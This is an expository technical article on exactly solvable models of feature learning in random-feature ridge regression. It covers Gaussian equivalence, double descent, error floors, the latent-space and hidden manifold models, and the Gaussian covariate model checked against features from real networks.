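# Solvable models of feature learning in random-feature regression

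## Random-feature regression and what counts as feature learning

Random-feature regression fits a function to data in two steps. A map with randomly drawn weights first turns each input into a list of numbers, the features. A linear formula then combines the features into a prediction, and training adjusts only that formula. Rahimi and Recht introduced the method in 2007. It can be seen as an approximation to kernel regression that takes less computation, where kernel regression predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function. It can also be seen as a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. Deep learning theorists study it for this second reason, because freezing the first layer often gives an exact formula for the error on new data when the input dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples are all large.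 Ordinary networks also adapt their first layer to the task, which is called feature learning and makes exact formulas much harder to get. Much recent theory tries to extend the exact calculations to networks that do adapt, to find out when learned features outperform random ones and by how much.

### The model and its readout

Let z be a vector of M latent features, the hidden variables that generate the data and on which the labels depend. In the plainest random-feature network z is simply the input. The first layer computes p observed features,

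x_j = φ(w_j·z/√M), for j = 1, …, p,

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU that sets negative numbers to zero, and the weight vectors w_j come from a random draw that ignores the data. The network outputs a·x, and the final layer a, the readout, is the only part that training touches. The labels are y = θ·z + ε, with θ a fixed vector of target weights and ε label noise of variance σ². Take every variable to have mean zero, since one can always subtract the means.

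Ridge regression picks the readout that minimises the average squared error on the n training samples plus a penalty λ|a|² on large weights. Stack the samples' observed features as the rows of a matrix X, and their labels in a vector y. The minimiser, in the form that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) use in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, is

â = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

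As λ goes to zero, the readout â becomes the ordinary least-squares solution if that solution is unique, and otherwise the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. The test error is the expected squared gap E(θ·z − â·x)² on a fresh sample. It excludes the noise in the fresh label, which would add the same σ² for every feature map.

### What "solvable" means

At any finite size, the test error depends on the particular samples and random weights drawn. In the proportional limit, where n, p and M all grow with their ratios fixed, this dependence vanishes and the test error converges to a deterministic value. The limit is natural for modern networks because the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas in classical statistics the samples come to far outnumber the parameters.

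Expanding the square gives a test error of ρ + q − 2m, where ρ is the variance of the target, q the variance of the prediction and m the covariance between the two. The hard part is finding q and m. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) proved that under mild conditions q and m converge to the solution of a short list of self-consistent equations, in which each unknown depends on the others. A computer solves these equations by iterating. "Solvable" means only that a problem with millions of weights reduces to finding a few numbers in this way, though there may be no simple formula for them.

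Theorists derive such equations in two main ways. The first, random matrix theory, starts from the closed form for â and finds the limits of expressions containing (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) describes this as replacing the random sample covariance with the true covariance, and λ with a different, "renormalised" ridge. The second, the replica method from statistical physics, averages over the random data by imagining several copies of the system and then letting the number of copies go to zero, a step that nobody can justify in general. Loureiro and colleagues derived their equations by the replica method and also proved them with Gaussian comparison inequalities, so the replica method gives correct equations for this family of models.

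The nonlinear function φ looks like an obstacle to all this. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found that it mostly isn't. Their random-feature network has the same limiting test error as one in which each feature is

x_j = μ₀ + μ₁ w_j·z/√M + μ⋆u_j,

where μ₀ is a constant (drop it once the means are gone), μ₁ measures the linear part of φ, μ⋆² is the variance of what remains, and the u_j are independent Gaussian noise. This replacement is Gaussian equivalence. Their informal explanation is that the nonlinear remainders of two different features are almost uncorrelated in high dimension, so they may as well be independent. According to *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023), replica calculations extended the equivalence to other losses before rigorous proofs caught up. *Universality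 Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) contains such a proof for random-feature models, where the wider equivalence had until then been a conjecture.

Gaussian equivalence has limits. For ridge regression, *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) shows that an equivalence with a more general Gaussian model still holds outside the proportional limit. But *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025), which allows other training losses and quadratic scaling, has to add non-Gaussian components back to the model.

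The best-known product of these calculations is the double descent curve. Take the simplest case, in which the p observed features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the target is itself a linear function of them with total variance r², and λ → 0. With γ = p/n, Hastie and colleagues give the limiting test error as

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Both expressions diverge at γ = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the readout has just enough freedom to fit every training label exactly but needs very large weights to do so. Past the threshold, many readouts fit perfectly, and the norm of the smallest one shrinks as p grows. If extra features also improve the approximation to the target, the test error falls, rises to a peak at p = n, and falls again. Mei and Montanari derived this curve for the random-feature network. They also found that tuning λ at each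 width removes the peak, so the error only falls as p grows. A difference in error between two feature maps near p = n with a tiny ridge may therefore come from the ridge rather than the features.

### The kernel regime and feature learning

Under some conditions, real networks behave like random-feature models. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) describe what they call lazy training, in which a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the random starting weights. The features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the start, so they don't change during training. For a two-layer network, this approximation is a random-feature model. Lazy training is also called the kernel regime, because it amounts to regression with a fixed kernel.

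The cause is scale. Suppose the output starts near zero, and multiply it by a large number α. A tiny movement of the weights now suffices to fit the labels, too tiny to alter the features. More exactly, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when

(distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature of the network in its weights) / (slope)²

is much less than one, and this quantity falls as 1/α. Width can have the same effect. If a two-layer network sums over p hidden units and multiplies the sum by c(p), it becomes lazy whenever p·c(p) grows without bound. With c(p) = 1/p the features keep moving even at infinite width. Whether a very wide network learns features is therefore partly a choice of the person who sets it up.

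From here on, feature learning means a change in the feature map caused by training on the task. Adding more random features does not count, however much it helps, and neither does tuning λ. Writing down features that correlate well with the latent variables does not count either, though such models are useful for working out how much good features would help. Hastie and colleagues say that the features in their own models are "not learned, but observed".

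The advantage of learned features depends on the problem, so a formula for it would be useful. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 100-dimensional data whose labels came from a network with three neurons. Test performance worsened as they pushed training towards the lazy regime, and levelled off at exactly the performance of the linear approximation. Convolutional networks for image recognition also lost accuracy as training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), however, applies random-feature models to a problem where the model must infer a new task from examples in its input. With more than about 4,000 training samples, the error on new tasks fell below that of an oracle that has memorised the training tasks. Good performance on unfamiliar tasks is therefore not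 enough to show feature learning.

### The error floor

Training the first layer leaves the latent variables and the target alone. What it changes is x. In the notation of Loureiro and colleagues, let Ψ = E[zzᵀ] be the latent covariance, Ω = E[xxᵀ] the observed covariance and Φ = E[zxᵀ] the cross-covariance between them. For any readout a,

E(θ·z − a·x)² = θᵀΨθ − 2aᵀΦᵀθ + aᵀΩa.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Ωa = Φᵀθ, so if Ω is invertible the best linear readout is

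a⋆ = Ω⁻¹Φᵀθ.

Put this back into the expression above and what remains is the error floor,

E₀ = θᵀΨθ − θᵀΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀθ.

The first term is the total variance of the target, and the second is the part of that variance that a linear readout of x can explain. The error of a linear readout cannot fall below E₀, however much data is available. Completing the square shows that the error of any other readout a exceeds that of a⋆ by exactly (a − a⋆)ᵀΩ(a − a⋆). These results do not require a Gaussian assumption.

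The next step does. Let r = θ·z − a⋆·x be the unexplained part of the target. Its covariance with the observed features is Φᵀθ − Ωa⋆, which is zero by the choice of a⋆. For most distributions zero covariance is a weak property, because the typical size of r could still vary with x. But if z and x are jointly Gaussian, then r, being a linear combination of them, is independent of x. The labels become

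y = a⋆·x + (r + ε),

and nothing in the pairs (x, y) distinguishes r from ε. Fitting θ·z through imperfect features is exactly the same regression problem as fitting a⋆·x through perfect ones, with label noise of variance σ² + E₀ in place of σ². Hastie and colleagues use this fact for regressions in which the analyst sees only some of the relevant variables.

Mei and Montanari found the same behaviour for targets with a nonlinear part, which their network cannot fit at all in the proportional limit. They compared a linear target with label noise of variance 0.5 against two noiseless targets with quadratic terms of the same variance. With 300 samples in 100 dimensions the three test errors came out very close. (The theory predicts a match if one also counts the noise in the fresh labels, since the quadratic part is missing from the prediction at test time too.)

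The identity also clears up something odd about double descent. In Mei and Montanari's network the test error diverges at p = n even for a linear target with no label noise whatever. Apply the identity to their Gaussian substitute, with Ψ = I and W the matrix whose rows are the w_j, and the floor comes out as

E₀ = θᵀ(I + (μ₁/μ⋆)²WᵀW/M)⁻¹θ.

This floor is positive for every finite ratio p/M because the readout has access only to x, and the labels, though noiseless as functions of z, are noisy as functions of x. By the same formula, the floor falls as p grows even when the first layer is not trained, so a lower floor is not by itself evidence of feature learning.

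### Three ways for features to change the test error

Suppose first that p < n and λ → 0. Putting noise of variance σ² + E₀ into the least-squares formula and adding the floor gives a test error of

E₀ + (σ² + E₀)γ/(1 − γ).

The floor E₀ contributes to the test error in two ways. Every linear readout has at least this much error, whatever the sample size. The floor also acts as noise that corrupts the fit, an effect that shrinks as n grows relative to p. This second contribution is E₀ multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which equals 1 when p is half of n and 9 when p is nine tenths of n, so lowering E₀ by 0.1 lowers the test error by 0.2 in the first case and by 1.0 in the second. Better features therefore help most when data are scarce, and the change in the floor alone understates their benefit. Tuning λ would reduce the larger figure.

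The remaining effect is alignment, meaning how much of the learnable part a⋆·x lies along the directions in which x varies most. It does not appear in the formula above, because plain least squares with p < n is indifferent to the scale of its inputs. Ridge regression isn't. Let ω_i be the variance of x along the i-th principal direction of Ω, and a⋆_i the component of a⋆ there. With unlimited data and a fixed λ, the closed form shrinks a⋆_i by the factor ω_i/(ω_i + λ), which adds

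Σ_i ω_i(a⋆_i)² · (λ/(ω_i + λ))²

to the floor. Here ω_i(a⋆_i)² is the amount of target variance that direction i carries. A direction with ω_i = 9λ loses 1% of it, one with ω_i = λ loses a quarter, and one with ω_i = λ/9 loses 81%. With limited data the renormalised ridge of Atanasov and colleagues takes the place of λ in this filter, and variance from the finite sample comes on top. When p > n the renormalised ridge stays positive even as λ goes to zero, so alignment matters there whether or not anyone asked for a penalty.

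Replacing x by Bx, where B is any invertible matrix, can change the alignment without changing the floor. Ω becomes BΩBᵀ, Φ becomes ΦBᵀ, and B cancels out of E₀, so the floor and the effective noise stay the same. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) give a small example in which they fit functions of one variable with Legendre polynomials, rescaled so that the high-degree ones shrink faster or slower. The rescaling made no difference with fewer polynomials than samples, but it raised or lowered the test error with more.

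Alignment also affects the best ridge penalty. Hastie and colleagues show that if the target spreads evenly over the principal directions of x, a tuned ridge always beats λ → 0. In one of their examples, the target lies entirely in the top directions, the test error keeps falling beyond the interpolation threshold, and the best penalty at large p is vanishingly small. A first layer that only amplifies the useful directions, without adding information about z, can therefore reduce the test error when samples are few.

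## Observed features as noisy mixtures of latent features

In the simplest model where the observed features x only partly reveal the latent features z, x is a linear mixture of z plus noise. Hastie and colleagues call this the latent space model. Every covariance in it has a simple formula, so we can calculate exactly how the correlation between x and z affects the test error.

### The latent-space model

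The labels are y = θ·z + ε as before, where z now consists of M independent standard Gaussian variables. The learner sees p ≥ M observed features

x_j = w_j·z + u_j,

where the w_j are fixed mixing weights and the u_j are independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each observed feature is a noisy measurement of one combination of the latent variables, with signal-to-noise ratio |w_j|². Let W be the p × M matrix whose rows are the w_j. The covariances are

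Ψ = I, Ω = I + WWᵀ, Φ = Wᵀ,

and the general expressions for the best readout and the error floor become

a⋆ = W(I + WᵀW)⁻¹θ and E₀ = θᵀ(I + WᵀW)⁻¹θ.

The vector a⋆ is a combination of the columns of W. Any direction perpendicular to those columns contains only noise, so the learnable part of the target lies entirely in the directions where x varies most.

To get an explicit formula, Hastie and colleagues set |w_j| = 1 and WᵀW = (p/M)I, so the measurements cover all latent directions equally. Then x has variance t = 1 + p/M in M directions and variance 1 in the other p − M. The floor is r²/t, where r² = |θ|².

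For p < n and no ridge, the test error is the least-squares expression already given, E₀ + (σ² + E₀)γ/(1 − γ) with γ = p/n. For p > n it depends on the renormalised ridge, call it κ, which at λ = 0 solves

Mt/(t + κ) + (p − M)/(1 + κ) = n.

One can read this as a count: a direction of variance ω uses up a fraction ω/(ω + κ) of a parameter, and the fractions must add up to the n labels that the readout fits. The test error is then

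[σ² + r²/t + (r² − r²/t)·(κ/(t + κ))²] / (1 − δ) − σ²,

where δ = (M/n)(t/(t + κ))² + ((p − M)/n)/(1 + κ)². The last term in the square brackets is the target variance lost to shrinkage, and the division by 1 − δ accounts for the finite sample. (Hastie and colleagues measure the error from a⋆·x instead of θ·z, which leaves out the floor. The formula here adds it back.)

With 20 samples per latent variable, no label noise and r² = 1, the lowest test error with fewer observed features than samples (p < n) is 0.18, at about p = 0.48n. The error diverges at p = n, as usual, then falls to 0.051 at p = 2n and 0.008 at p = 10n, and approaches 0.0026 as p goes to infinity.

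### Why more features help past the interpolation threshold

Every new feature measures z again with independent noise, and a readout can reduce this noise by averaging. The floor r²/(1 + p/M) therefore falls roughly as M/p. The floor also acts as label noise during fitting, so lowering it makes the readout less noisy too.

This would not be enough if the fit shrank the useful coefficients too much. The smallest-norm solution generally shrinks them once p > n, but in the example with p = 2n the effect is small. There κ is 1.05 and the directions that contain information about z have variance 41, so their coefficients keep 97.5% of their size, while those on the pure noise directions keep 49%. The readout uses the noise directions to fit the training labels exactly, but it puts only a small weight on each of many directions, so they add limited error on a fresh sample.

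The feature noise also does the work of a ridge penalty. When p is much larger than n, the p noise terms in each sample nearly average out, and the matrix of inner products between the training samples is approximately

XXᵀ ≈ (p/M)(ZZᵀ + M·I),

where Z holds the latent vectors of the samples as rows. Ridge regression on z itself would use ZZᵀ + nλI. Regression on very many noisy features without any penalty is therefore close to regression on the true latent features with penalty λ = M/n.

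Hastie and colleagues use this built-in ridge to explain why the best λ vanishes at large p, even with some label noise. By their result for uncorrelated features, the best penalty would be (σ²/r²)(M/n) if z were visible. The feature noise already supplies a penalty of M/n, which is larger than the best penalty whenever the label noise is smaller than the signal, so there is no reason to add more.

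For the test error to be low, the number of samples n must be large compared with the number of latent variables M, however many features are observed. With no label noise and unlimited observed features, the test error is 0.45 at n = M and 0.0026 at n = 20M.

### Uncorrelated features and the fraction c²

In the latent-space model, adding features both lowers the floor and improves the alignment. To separate these effects, suppose that the observed features are uncorrelated with unit variance, so that x has the same variance in every direction. Suppose also that the target has variance 1 and that there is no label noise or ridge penalty. If c² is the fraction of the target's variance that is linearly predictable from x, then c is the correlation between the target and its best linear prediction, and the floor is 1 − c².

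By the error-floor identity, fitting this target is the same problem as fitting a fully visible target of variance c² with label noise of variance 1 − c². Put these two numbers into the formula for uncorrelated features, and add the floor:

- for γ < 1, (1 − c²) + (1 − c²)γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − c²)/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1, (1 − c²) + c²(1 − 1/γ) + (1 − c²)/(γ − 1)

With half as many features as samples, the test error is 2(1 − c²). It equals 1.0 for c² = 0.5 and 0.2 for c² = 0.9. With twice as many features as samples, it is

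0.5c² + 2(1 − c²),

which gives 1.25 and 0.65. The term 0.5c² appears because n samples span only half of a 2n-dimensional feature space, and the smallest-norm readout is zero in the other half.

Predicting zero for every input gives a test error of 1, the variance of the target. At p = 2n, the fitted readout does better only if 2 − 1.5c² < 1, or c² > 2/3. For a general ratio γ = p/n, the condition is c² > γ below the interpolation threshold and c² > γ/(2γ − 1) above it. Above the threshold, the bound falls from 1 towards 1/2 as γ grows, so without a ridge, features that explain less than half of the target's variance never do better than predicting zero there.

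A well-chosen ridge penalty always does at least as well as predicting zero, since an infinite penalty predicts zero. With the optimal penalty that Hastie and colleagues derive, the test error at p = 2n drops from 1.25 to 0.89 for c² = 0.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.62 for c² = 0.9. The penalty helps more when the features are poor because much of the error then comes from fitting noise, whereas most of the error with good features comes from having too few samples to determine the readout, which a penalty can't make up for.

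The table shows how much alignment contributes to the latent-space model's performance. It compares the earlier example, with 20 samples per latent variable, to uncorrelated features that have exactly the same floor.

| p/n | Error floor | Test error, latent-space model | Test error, uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.901 |

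The two models have the same test error at p = n/2, where the scale of the inputs does not affect plain least squares. At p = 2n the test error is ten times higher with the uncorrelated features, and at p = 10n it is more than a hundred times higher, although these features contain just as much information about the target. A high correlation with the latent features therefore does not guarantee a low test error when p > n.

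Hastie and colleagues also let c² grow with the number of uncorrelated features by setting 1 − c² = (1 + γ)^(−a) for some a > 0. If the target is stronger than the label noise and a is small enough, the test error without a ridge penalty is lowest past the interpolation threshold, but it rises again when γ gets large. In the latent-space model without label noise, the test error doesn't rise again, because the useful directions gain variance as fast as the shrinkage increases.

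### The hidden manifold model

Real observations are seldom linear in whatever generates them. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, allow a nonlinear step. They draw z from a standard Gaussian, compute the label from θ·z/√M, and set

x_j = φ(w_j·z/√M).

This formula is the same as the random-feature network's, except that x is now the data, for instance the pixels of an image. The vector z contains the few underlying variables that determine both the image and its label. The case of interest is M < p, where the data lie on a curved M-dimensional surface inside a p-dimensional space.

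Gaussian equivalence turns this back into a linear mixture, the substitute μ₀ + μ₁ w_j·z/√M + μ⋆u_j already introduced. With g a standard Gaussian variable, its coefficients are

μ₀ = E[φ(g)], μ₁ = E[gφ(g)], μ⋆² = E[φ(g)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

Dividing by μ⋆ and dropping the constant gives the latent-space model, except that each feature has a signal-to-noise ratio of about (μ₁/μ⋆)² instead of 1. The nonlinearity affects the model only through this ratio and, if there is a ridge, through the overall scale. Gerace and colleagues give the coefficients for the sign function and for erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, and Mei and Montanari use those for the ReLU.

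| φ | μ₀ | μ₁ | μ⋆ | (μ₁/μ⋆)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 0 | 0.651 | 0.200 | 10.6 |
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 2.75 |
| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.603 | 1.75 |

If the projection covers all latent directions equally, the floor for a linear target is r²/(1 + (μ₁/μ⋆)²p/M). With ten observed features per latent variable, this floor is 0.9% of the target variance for erf, 3.5% for the ReLU and 5.4% for the sign function. Features with μ₁ = 0, such as a suitably shifted absolute value, have no linear component in z, so their floor is the target's full variance. For a target that is linear in x itself, Hastie and colleagues proved that such features give the same limiting error as p independent ones, even though only M random numbers generate them all.

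Gerace and colleagues mostly study classification, where the label is the sign of θ·z. With erf features, M/p = 0.1, squared loss and the best ridge penalty, they find that the error rate levels off at 3.25% as the number of samples grows. The floor accounts for this error rate, since the best linear readout from a Gaussian projection with these ratios explains 98.96% of the variance of θ·z. Two Gaussian variables with correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π, which is 3.25% for c² = 0.9896.

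The error grows with M/p. When M/p is small, the error is low even for p > n, as long as n is at least roughly M. A linear classifier can thus find the hidden low-dimensional structure without training the features. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) contains a similar result for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. If the surface is close enough to linear, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with the number of latent variables.

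### Orthogonal and Gaussian projections

Gerace and colleagues compared independent Gaussian projection weights with random orthogonal ones, scaled so that projected vectors have the same average length. They tested both in ridge regression and logistic classification, using the sign function and two samples per latent dimension. Orthogonal projections had lower test error in every case, with both a tiny ridge and the best one, and needed fewer features to approach the kernel limit, where the number of features is infinite. The error curves otherwise had the same shape, including the peak.

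Their formula depends on the projection only through the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Deterministic matrices from signal processing, such as the Hadamard and discrete cosine matrices, give the same eigenvalues as the random orthogonal ones, so they should perform equally well. Simulations with M = 256 confirmed this.

At least part of the advantage comes from a lower floor. For a target with no preferred direction, the floor is the average of r²/(1 + (μ₁/μ⋆)²s) over the eigenvalues s of WᵀW/M. Because this expression is convex in s, the average for a fixed sum of eigenvalues is smallest when they are all equal. An orthogonal projection makes them equal when p ≥ M, while a Gaussian projection gives some latent directions too much weight and others too little. With the sign function and p = 2M, the floor is 22% of the target variance for the orthogonal projection and 30% for the Gaussian one.

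### Where Gaussian equivalence holds

The proof by Mei and Montanari covers only ridge regression. For general losses, Gerace and colleagues obtained their formula by the replica method. Dhifallah and Lu later proved it for the Gaussian substitute, and *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* proves that the result carries over to the nonlinear features. That proof requires Gaussian latent variables, Gaussian projection weights, a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty such as a ridge, and a smooth odd function φ. It does not cover the ReLU or deterministic projections, although simulations with the ReLU agree with the theory.

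*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the condition on the weights. Its theorem applies to one given weight matrix, which may come from training, and bounds how far the joint distribution of target and prediction is from Gaussian. This matters for feature learning because trained weights are not independent random draws. Small groups of features may be strongly correlated, but the features as a whole must not be, and the readout must avoid the few directions in which they are most dependent. The conditions are stricter for functions with a quadratic component, like the ReLU, than for odd functions. For data from deep generators, Goldt and colleagues offer only a conjecture, but their equations matched simulations on images generated by networks trained on small photographs.

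The equivalence can fail once n and p grow like M² instead of M. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* shows why, using regression on all quadratic polynomials of z. Suppose the target is proportional to (v·z)² − 1, where v is a unit vector. With about M² samples, the readout partly learns this function, so its predictions contain a multiple of it, which has a skewed distribution. The Gaussian substitute has the right variances and covariances but no skew. It still gives the correct answer if the training and test losses are both squared, because squared error depends only on variances and covariances, but it fails if training uses hinge loss or the test measure is the share of wrong labels. The fix is to keep v·z as it is and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables.

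In the proportional limit too, test error under squared loss is largely insensitive to whether the features are Gaussian. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model on 50 samples of 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. Under squared loss, the test error matched that of Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance, even though the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute-value loss into the training objective, the test errors no longer matched. Their general theory for such cases relies on a comparison principle that they conjecture but do not prove.

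Ridge regression with squared test error avoids both of these failures, but clustered data may still cause errors. According to the survey of earlier work in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, replacing a mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian of matching covariance can give the wrong test error, either because the clusters have different covariances or because the target weights correlate with the cluster structure.

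## A general model with any covariance between latent and observed features

The models so far derive the covariances from a formula that relates the observed features x to the latent features z. Features from a trained network have no such formula. The Gaussian covariate model of Loureiro and colleagues instead takes the three covariance matrices Ψ, Ω and Φ as inputs, however they arose, and gives the test error as a function of them. One can therefore measure the covariances of a real network's features and compare the predicted error with the actual one.

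### The Gaussian covariate model

Each sample is a pair (z, x) of jointly Gaussian vectors with mean zero, where z has covariance Ψ, x has covariance Ω, and their cross-covariance is Φ. The labels are y = θ·z + ε, and the learner observes only x and y. The three matrices can be any that form a valid joint covariance. This requires that Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ, the covariance of the error in the best linear prediction of z from x, have no negative eigenvalues, so the error floor E₀ can't be negative.

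*Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) describes z and x as two linear views of one underlying Gaussian vector. It uses this form to track the test error during gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The latent-space model is one special case. Kernel regression is another, with z = x and all three matrices equal to a diagonal matrix of the kernel's eigenvalues.

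As before, the test error of a fitted readout â is ρ − 2m + q. In terms of the three matrices, the target variance ρ, the covariance m between target and prediction, and the prediction variance q are

ρ = θᵀΨθ, m = θᵀΦâ, q = âᵀΩâ.

Loureiro and colleagues proved equations for the limits of m and q that hold for general convex losses as well as ridge regression. If the labels are the signs of θ·z, then m, q and ρ also determine the share of labels predicted wrongly, which is arccos(m/√(ρq))/π.

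### The equations for ridge regression

Let ω_i be the variance of x along the i-th principal direction of Ω, and let b_i be the covariance between the target and the component of x in that direction. The b_i are the entries of b = Φᵀθ in the principal basis. Loureiro and colleagues use six unknowns, which for ridge regression reduce to three. With label noise included, the equations are

κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ_i ω_i/(ω_i + κ),

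m = Σ_i b_i²/(ω_i + κ),

q = Σ_i ω_i b_i²/(ω_i + κ)² + δ(ρ − 2m + q + σ²),

where δ = (1/n) Σ_i ω_i²/(ω_i + κ)².

The first equation gives the renormalised ridge κ. The best readout has the coefficient b_i/ω_i in direction i, but the fitted readout averages only b_i/(ω_i + κ). This average readout produces m and the first term of q. The second term of q is the scatter of the fitted readout around its average, which comes from the particular sample. The scatter is proportional to the expected squared error on a fresh noisy label, so q appears on both sides. Solving for it gives

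test error = [σ² + ρ − Σ_i b_i²(ω_i + 2κ)/(ω_i + κ)²] / (1 − δ) − σ².

Only κ needs a computer, and finding it means solving one equation in one unknown.

Loureiro and colleagues also found that the training error is a fixed multiple of the test error. In the present notation,

training error = (λ/κ)² × (test error + σ²).

The multiple depends on the spectrum of Ω, the sample size and the ridge, but not on the target.

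### What changes when only Φ changes

If Φ changes while Ψ and Ω stay fixed, ρ doesn't change. Neither do κ and δ, which depend only on the ω_i, n and λ. Φ affects the test error only through b = Φᵀθ, so it doesn't matter how well x tracks parts of z that the target doesn't use. The sign of Φ doesn't matter either, because the b_i enter as squares and the readout can change sign to compensate.

Let s_i = b_i²/ω_i be the target variance that direction i carries, and r_i = ω_i/(ω_i + κ) the fraction of the coefficient that survives shrinkage. Then m = Σ s_i r_i, and the first term of q is Σ s_i r_i². If direction i comes to carry a little more of the target, say an amount s, three things happen:

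- m rises by s·r_i, which lowers the test error by 2s·r_i.
- The average readout's predictions vary more, which raises the test error by s·r_i².
- Less of the target looks like noise to the fit, so the scatter shrinks.

Together these lower the test error by

s·r_i(2 − r_i)/(1 − δ).

A direction with r_i = 0.9 therefore gains 0.99s/(1 − δ), while one with r_i = 0.1 gains only 0.19s/(1 − δ), so the same extra correlation produces a gain about five times larger in the first direction. The floor E₀ = ρ − Σ s_i changes by the same amount in both cases because it depends only on the sum.

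When Φ = 0, the features contain no information about the target, so m = 0. But q = δ(ρ + σ²)/(1 − δ) is positive because the readout fits chance correlations in the sample. The test error is therefore larger than ρ, the error from predicting zero.

### Same spectrum, different test error

One example has 2n independent latent variables of variance 1 and a target that depends equally on only the first n, without label noise. One feature map multiplies those n variables by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. A second map multiplies the other n by 3 instead. Both maps have the same Ψ and Ω, with variance 9 in n directions and 1 in the other n. Both also contain the full latent vector, so both floors are zero.

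As λ → 0, the equation for κ becomes 9/(9 + κ) + 1/(1 + κ) = 1, which gives κ = 3. Coefficients in the high-variance directions keep 75% of their size and those in the low-variance directions keep 25%, so δ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. With ρ = 1, the test error is 0.25²/0.375 = 0.167 for the first map and 0.75²/0.375 = 1.5 for the second. The table also includes two more cases with the same Ω and the results for the best λ.

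| Where the target lies | Error floor | Test error, λ → 0 | Test error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-variance directions | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Equally in both | 0 | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| Low-variance directions | 0 | 1.500 | 0.984 |
| Half in high-variance directions, half invisible | 0.5 | 1.417 | 0.813 |

The last row is the most surprising. Features that capture only half of the target, but in their strongest directions, do better than features that capture all of it in their weakest directions, even after tuning the ridge. With unlimited data, the order would reverse.

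Loureiro and colleagues ran a similar comparison for kernel regression. They fixed the feature variances at ω_i ∝ i⁻² and let the target variance per direction fall as i^(−a), for four values of a between 1.25 and 2. They simulated learning curves, which plot error against sample size. The curves varied with a and matched the theory for all four values.

The same effect appears in large image networks. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights as fixed features for ridge regression. They compared networks with random weights to networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining spread the variance across more directions, although one might expect it to compress the features into fewer. For a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the i-th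 largest feature variance fell roughly as i^(−1.48) with random weights and more slowly, as i^(−1.26), after pretraining.

The pretrained features nevertheless gave better predictions, because more of the target lay in their top directions. By the same estimates, the target variance per direction fell as i^(−1.02) for the random network and i^(−1.13) for the pretrained one. With a tuned ridge, doubling the number of samples cut the test error by about 1% with the random features and about 8% with the pretrained ones.

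The spectrum alone is therefore a poor guide to performance. Wei and colleagues tested a formula that uses only the spectrum, a signal strength and a noise level, and chose the last two to best fit the observed errors. Across five dataset-network pairs, the correlation between its predictions and the actual test error ranged from 0.08 to 0.98.

A much older estimator, generalised cross-validation, reached correlations of at least 0.98 on all five. It multiplies the training error by (κ/λ)², with κ estimated from the training samples. This is the relation above between training and test error, solved for the test error. It doesn't require measuring the alignment separately, because the training error already reflects it.

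### Measuring the covariances of real features

To apply the model to real images, it seems that one would first have to find the latent features, which nobody knows. For ridge regression this is unnecessary. As Loureiro and colleagues point out, z and θ enter the equations only through ρ and b, and both are averages that involve the labels:

ρ = average of y², b = average of y·x.

Any latent features that reproduce the labels exactly through a linear formula give the same prediction. The only remaining step is to estimate Ω, the average of xxᵀ. Loureiro and colleagues computed such averages over a whole dataset and then fitted ridge regressions to small random subsets of it.

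Their first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with labels +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. They compared four kinds of features:

- the raw pixels
- 1,953 random features with the erf function
- the kernel that random features approach as their number grows
- 1,953 features from a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of filters designed for images

With λ = 0.01 and up to 5,000 samples, the theory matched the training and test errors of all four, including the double descent peaks.

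The second test used learned features. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,352 ReLU units to tell items worn above the waist from those worn below in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They saved the network after 0, 5, 50 and 200 epochs (passes through the data). Each time, they removed the last layer and refitted a readout on the remaining features with λ = 10⁻⁵. The theory again matched the simulations closely at all four stages.

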